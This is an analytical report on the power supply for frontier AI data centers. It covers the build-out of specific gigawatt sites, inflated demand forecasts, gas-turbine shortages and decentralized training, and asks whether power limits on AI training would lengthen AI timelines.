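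OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported a plan for 1.2 GW, to be completed in 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the other two were operating by 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW. That date is based on how long the earlier buildings took. If it is right, the companies met their schedule. Oracle also planned to add 600 MW at Abilene, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Epoch AI's projection for the site does not include this expansion.

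xAI, now part of SpaceX, has two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older one at 340 MW. At the newer one, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows capacity rising from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, and SpaceX's filing for its stock offering supports these figures. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which makes it the largest AI data center it knows of. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that a third building would bring the whole complex to almost 2 GW, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI’s ‘Colossus’ data center* (2025).

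Amazon is building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* gives its planned size as 2.2 GW. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's own chips were already running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that capacity reached 1.037 GW in October 2026.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the least advanced. *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* (Jain, 2026) lists an initial capacity of 2 GW, expandable to 5 GW. Satellite images from September show three completed buildings and several others under construction, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) still puts the campus's operating power at zero.

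| Site | Announced power | IT power when complete | Completion | IT power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 GW | 0.82 GW | 2026 | 0.82 GW |
| Colossus 1 and 2 | Almost 2 GW | 1.87 GW | Early 2027 | 1.59 GW |
| New Carlisle | 2.2 GW | 1.93 GW | March 2028 | 1.04 GW |
| Hyperion | 2 GW | 2.06 GW | End of 2029 | 0 |

Abilene's completion date comes from the companies, and the other dates are Epoch AI's projections. Together the sites already have about half the IT power that Epoch AI expects them to have when complete.

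The gigawatt campuses are running somewhat late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast in November 2025 that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later estimates, with its usual allowance for overhead added, put New Carlisle's date around March, Colossus 2's by June and Abilene's around November, which are delays of two to four months. Hyperion has slipped further. Epoch AI had expected its first phase in January 2028 but now projects no operating power until the end of that year, when the local utility expects to finish two gas plants beside the campus.

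Colossus 2 now has more than a gigawatt of IT power and nearly 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which matches the size Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026. The 10 GW cluster he forecast for 2028 looks much less likely, since the largest site Epoch AI projects for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW. That capacity is close to EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW for the largest training run.

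A company could still start a larger site in time, since Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in 16 months. Developers can also train one model across several campuses, as Google DeepMind has done, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. But 10 GW would be almost two-thirds of the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites Epoch AI covers.

### Which sites train models

The owner of a gigawatt site can divide it among many jobs and customers, so the site is not necessarily a gigawatt training cluster. OpenAI has said it runs both training and inference at Abilene. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of that site's computing capacity. Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2. New Carlisle serves only Anthropic, but Epoch AI's account of the site does not separate training from inference.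 Hyperion will host Meta's largest training cluster, according to Digital Watch's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape as Meta marks progress on Hyperion*, but the site is not operating yet.

Known training runs have used much less than these sites' power capacity. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest by training compute, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The highest known power draw is still the hundred-odd megawatts that Poleg reports, roughly a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. No site had a gigawatt of IT power before mid-2026, so a model trained on that much power at one site would have had little time to be released. The buildings show that companies could soon carry out a gigawatt run, but there is no public evidence that any has done so.

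### Duplicate requests and inflated forecasts

Koomey's warning about inflated demand mainly concerns projects at an earlier stage. Developers approach several utilities while they look for the best site, and Koomey says many utilities treat these inquiries as legitimate requests for power. Utilities also have reasons to accept high numbers, since they earn money from new sales and investment, and an outage is more dangerous for them than spare capacity that customers pay for. Technology companies want to be sure they will have power if they decide to build.

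James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, has said that the queues of interconnection requests may be overstated by "anywhere from three to five times". If so, 100 GW of requests would lead to 20 to 33 GW of connected projects. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers draw about half the capacity they request, so those projects would use even less on average.

Utilities' forecasts appear less inflated than the queues. In 2025, the consulting firm Grid Strategies found that utilities expected data-center demand to grow by about 90 GW by 2030, while market analysts' figures supported about 65 GW. The utilities' figure is nearly 40% higher, far less than Burke's factor of three to five. The gap is probably smaller because many utilities already discount the requests they receive. Some forecasters have also begun to correct their estimates. PJM, the largest US grid operator, lowered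 its forecast of demand growth in January 2026, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*.

These discounts should not apply equally to every project. If a developer asks five utilities for 1 GW each and builds one data center, 4 of the 5 GW in the queues will never exist, but the data center is still a full gigawatt. Once a company has poured foundations and installed chillers, it has shown which request was real. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, so duplicate requests can hardly inflate its totals.

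Sites under construction can still open late, or end up smaller than planned if demand weakens. In the Latitude Media interview, Koomey said analysts have some idea of what companies plan for the next two or three years, though companies may cancel part of it. Utilities can screen out some speculation by requiring developers to pay in advance or commit to paying for power even if they don't use it.

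The record so far justifies allowing for months of delay at the named sites, but not dividing their capacity by three or five. A much larger discount is appropriate for Hyperion's possible expansion to 5 GW and for the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that Stargate's US sites will exceed 9 GW by 2029. Work has begun at all seven Stargate sites, but only 0.3 GW of that capacity was operating in April 2026.

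## Whether power supply limits AI progress

The claim that power limits AI can mean three things. Power may be scarce at a particular site, so a developer has to wait for it. It may be the binding constraint on training, meaning that only more power would speed up growth. Or a shortage of power may delay AI timelines. Scarcity at one site does not constrain training if the developer can build elsewhere, and a constraint on training delays timelines only if better chips and algorithms fail to make up for it.

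### Delays at individual sites

There is good evidence that power is scarce at many sites. Before connecting a new power plant or data center, a grid operator studies how it would change the flow of power and which lines would need upgrading. The magazine article *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. When xAI opened its first Memphis site in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines.

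Koomey emphasizes how long it takes to get equipment. He told Latitude Media that backup generators already had a wait of a couple of years, and that transmission lines and power plants also take time to build. He said a year in the "world of bits" is like 10 or 20 years in the world of atoms. In his August 2026 talk, he again listed the lead time for generation equipment among the limits on AI computing.

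He illustrates how such limits encourage efficiency with the Berkeley Lab supercomputer, which engineers redesigned to run on 16 to 18 MW instead of 40. That saving, a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, equals about two and a half years of progress in AI chips at the usual 40% a year. But a developer whose power needs grow 2.6x a year would use it up in about 11 months. The laboratory also had a fixed supply at one location, whereas an AI company can look for power elsewhere. Still, the shortage reduced the supercomputer's electricity use without stopping the project.

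### How large a training run the supply could support

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^29 operations.

| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW for one run, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
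| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, images or other data) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | Training steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was likely feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. This order is far from certain because the ranges overlap so much.

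They started from about 40 GW of US data-center capacity and assumed it would grow 15% a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might control a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives about 8 GW. The run would need about 6 GW. The margin is thin, since at EPRI's central growth rate of 2.6x a year the requirement would rise from 6 to 8 GW in less than four months. On these central assumptions, power allows the trend to continue until about 2030 but not much longer.

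The 15% comes from forecasts of data-center growth, which the researchers used as a proxy for how much power suppliers could provide. Koomey thinks such forecasts are probably too high, but demand can fall short of a forecast even when suppliers could have met it, and Epoch AI called its own figure arguably conservative. AI capacity has since grown quickly, reaching about 30 GW worldwide in late 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If half of that was in the United States, the share EPRI's report assumes, the country already had half of the AI capacity that the 2024 study allowed for 2030.

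Epoch AI's forecast with EPRI does not model supply limits in detail, and Epoch refers readers to the 2024 study for those. The top of the forecast, 16 GW, is twice the study's central estimate but well within the study's range.

### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get 10 GW of power at one site could split a training run across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, examines a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange results and update their copies before starting the next batch.

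In a run of about 100 days, each batch would take nearly five seconds to process. Exchanging the results over 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable would take about 0.22 seconds, if each link carried 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

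Finding the power would be harder. In the study, Epoch AI places the data centers beside gas plants that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, but concedes that these plants probably could not supply that much. Many of them have spare capacity because they run mainly during peak demand, when the grid would need it. A spread-out network would also be less reliable and more complicated to run, and it would need permits in many states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread a training run widely only above about 10 GW. It concludes that power is a major challenge but unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly.

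This design depends on large data centers with dedicated cables. Training instead on scattered computers over the ordinary internet is unlikely to reach frontier levels of compute this decade, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

### Why developers pay to avoid waiting

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argued similarly in July 2026 that companies that can afford AI chips can probably afford the power to run them.

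The costs in Epoch AI's two studies support this. The 10 GW cluster's data centers would cost about $90 billion and its servers $150 billion. Gas plants to supply it would cost $9 billion at the 2024 study's estimate of $900 per kilowatt, or $25 billion with carbon capture. If the servers sat idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, they would lose roughly $44 billion of their value, because the computing performance a dollar buys doubles about every two years. These figures are rough, and the turbine shortage has probably raised the price of gas plants since 2024, but they show why a developer might build its own power plant even when grid electricity is cheaper.

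### Gas turbines and their delivery dates

Aschenbrenner, like Koomey, treats power as a leading constraint, but he expects developers to overcome it, largely with natural gas. According to an analysis cited in the 2024 study, the United States could drill enough gas to supply another 100 GW for AI, although the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, warned that pipelines could be an obstacle.

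Gas turbines are now the more immediate problem. GE Vernova's backlog grew by 16 GW in a single quarter, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's lead times are three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW (EconoTimes, 2026, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*).

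A company that orders a large gas turbine today may not receive it until after 2030. This makes Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster very unlikely by then, since its turbines would take about a year and a half of the world's manufacturing capacity. The United States added about 25 GW of gas power a year during its building boom of the 2000s. A 4 GW cluster would need 6% of one year's turbine manufacturing capacity, and a company that already has turbines on order could build it on time. The shortage therefore mainly affects which companies can build clusters of that size, and when.

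Suppliers and developers are also responding to the gas turbine shortage. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Some developers are buying used turbines, and others are turning to industrial boilers and steam turbines (Robb, 2026, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*). These measures may not end the shortage soon. Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

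On-site generation has mostly been a temporary solution. Works in Progress notes that grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

### Flexible demand and batteries

Utilities build the grid for a few hours of peak demand, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW if new data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% at peak times. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Even if all those hours fell within a 100-day training run, they would lengthen it by less than 1%.

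Interrupting inference is more noticeable. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, which favors the idea, accepts that AI services might be slower and less reliable on a very hot day. There are also technical problems, and Ostrovsky observes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

Batteries could cover some of the peak hours. They run down after a few hours, so they cannot replace a power plant, but companies can install them quickly. Texas went from almost no battery storage in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025.

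### Power compared with chips, money and local opposition

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, but it assumes this rather than demonstrating it. Anthropic estimates that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and argues that the country's energy system is not equipped for such growth. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Both companies know their own plans, but they also want governments to make power easier to obtain.

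The size of known training runs suggests that total power is not yet the limit. The largest known run drew about 100 megawatts, less than 1% of the world's AI power capacity in late 2025. A developer could use much more power for training, but would have to divert it from experiments and paying customers.

Chip supply may limit AI progress as much as power does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, well below the 4.2x annual trend in training compute. The largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply for several years by using a larger share of the chips, but not forever. Sales figures alone cannot show whether factory capacity, budgets or a lack of power held growth to 2.5x.

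Money is becoming a limit too. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Two more doublings would bring that to about 8% if the economy stayed the same size. The 10 GW cluster would cost $240 billion, more than a third of this year's total. By comparison, HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* describes a 2035 scenario in which US data centers pay about $85 billion a year for electricity. Companies are therefore more likely to lack the revenue to justify new clusters than the money to pay their electricity bills.

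Local opposition could block both data centers and the power plants that serve them. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed its turbines. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* argues that people will resist having power plants nearby for a technology they expect to take their jobs. Twenty counties account for 60% of planned US data-center capacity, according to HEC Paris, so restrictions in a few places could delay many projects. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

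Power supply causes delays at many sites, but the evidence that it is the main limit on training is weak. It could become the main limit around 2030 if training keeps growing at its current rate, though money or chips could run short first.

### What slower growth in power would do to timelines

If the power of the largest cluster stopped growing, but chips became 40% more efficient each year and training runs 15% longer, training compute could still grow by 1.4 × 1.15 = 1.6x a year instead of 4.2x. Better algorithms contribute another factor of about three a year. The combined gain would fall from 12.6x to 4.8x a year, and progress that used to take one year would take ln(12.6) ÷ ln(4.8), or about 1.6 years.

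The table adds a milder case, in which power grows by half each year, and shows how the results change if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. The figures are simple arithmetic, not a published forecast.

| Growth in cluster power | Growth in training compute | Time for one year's progress, algorithms unaffected | Time for one year's progress, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
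| 2.6x a year | 4.2x a year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5x a year | 2.4x a year | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| None | 1.6x a year | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |

These figures assume that capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, and that developers can afford to keep replacing old chips with better ones at the same site. The most important assumption in the third column is that algorithmic progress does not depend on compute. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

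Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. They study the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, as in the last column. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. They describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model does not allow for AI speeding up software research enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute.

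*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) falls between these views. In its model, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If research compute grew 1.6x a year instead of 4.2x, the pace after two years would be about 38% as fast, given equally capable AI. But more capable AI also makes research more productive. The paper assumes that, with the same compute, research would go ten times as fast with AI that can surpass top human experts as with AI that can only automate coding. This could offset part of the effect of a power shortage if AI reached that level before the shortage became severe.

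*Slowdown After 2028* argues for a longer delay, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. The scaling done in the about six years since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. That is close to the bottom right of the table, but a wait that long also assumes that AI will not have reached crucial capabilities by then and that current methods of training models to reason will prove too limited. These three models cover slower compute growth from any cause, so they show what a severe power shortage could do, but not that one is likely.

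### Why low electricity forecasts do not imply long timelines

Electricity use could be lower than forecast if customers want less AI, developers cannot get power, or computing becomes more efficient. Only the first two would slow AI progress, because they reduce the amount of computing.

Koomey's guess of one more doubling would put US data centers at 384 TWh in 2030, while Berkeley Lab's central projection is 649 TWh. If better chips and software explained the whole difference, AI would have as much computing in either case. If weak demand or a lack of power explained it, data centers would do about 40% less computing. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5x a year, and at that rate the shortfall would amount to a delay of about seven months. The delay would be longer if the whole shortfall fell on AI, and it would keep increasing if growth stayed slow after 2030. Figures on the amount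 of computing, such as Epoch AI's data on chip sales, can help distinguish these cases, but electricity totals cannot.
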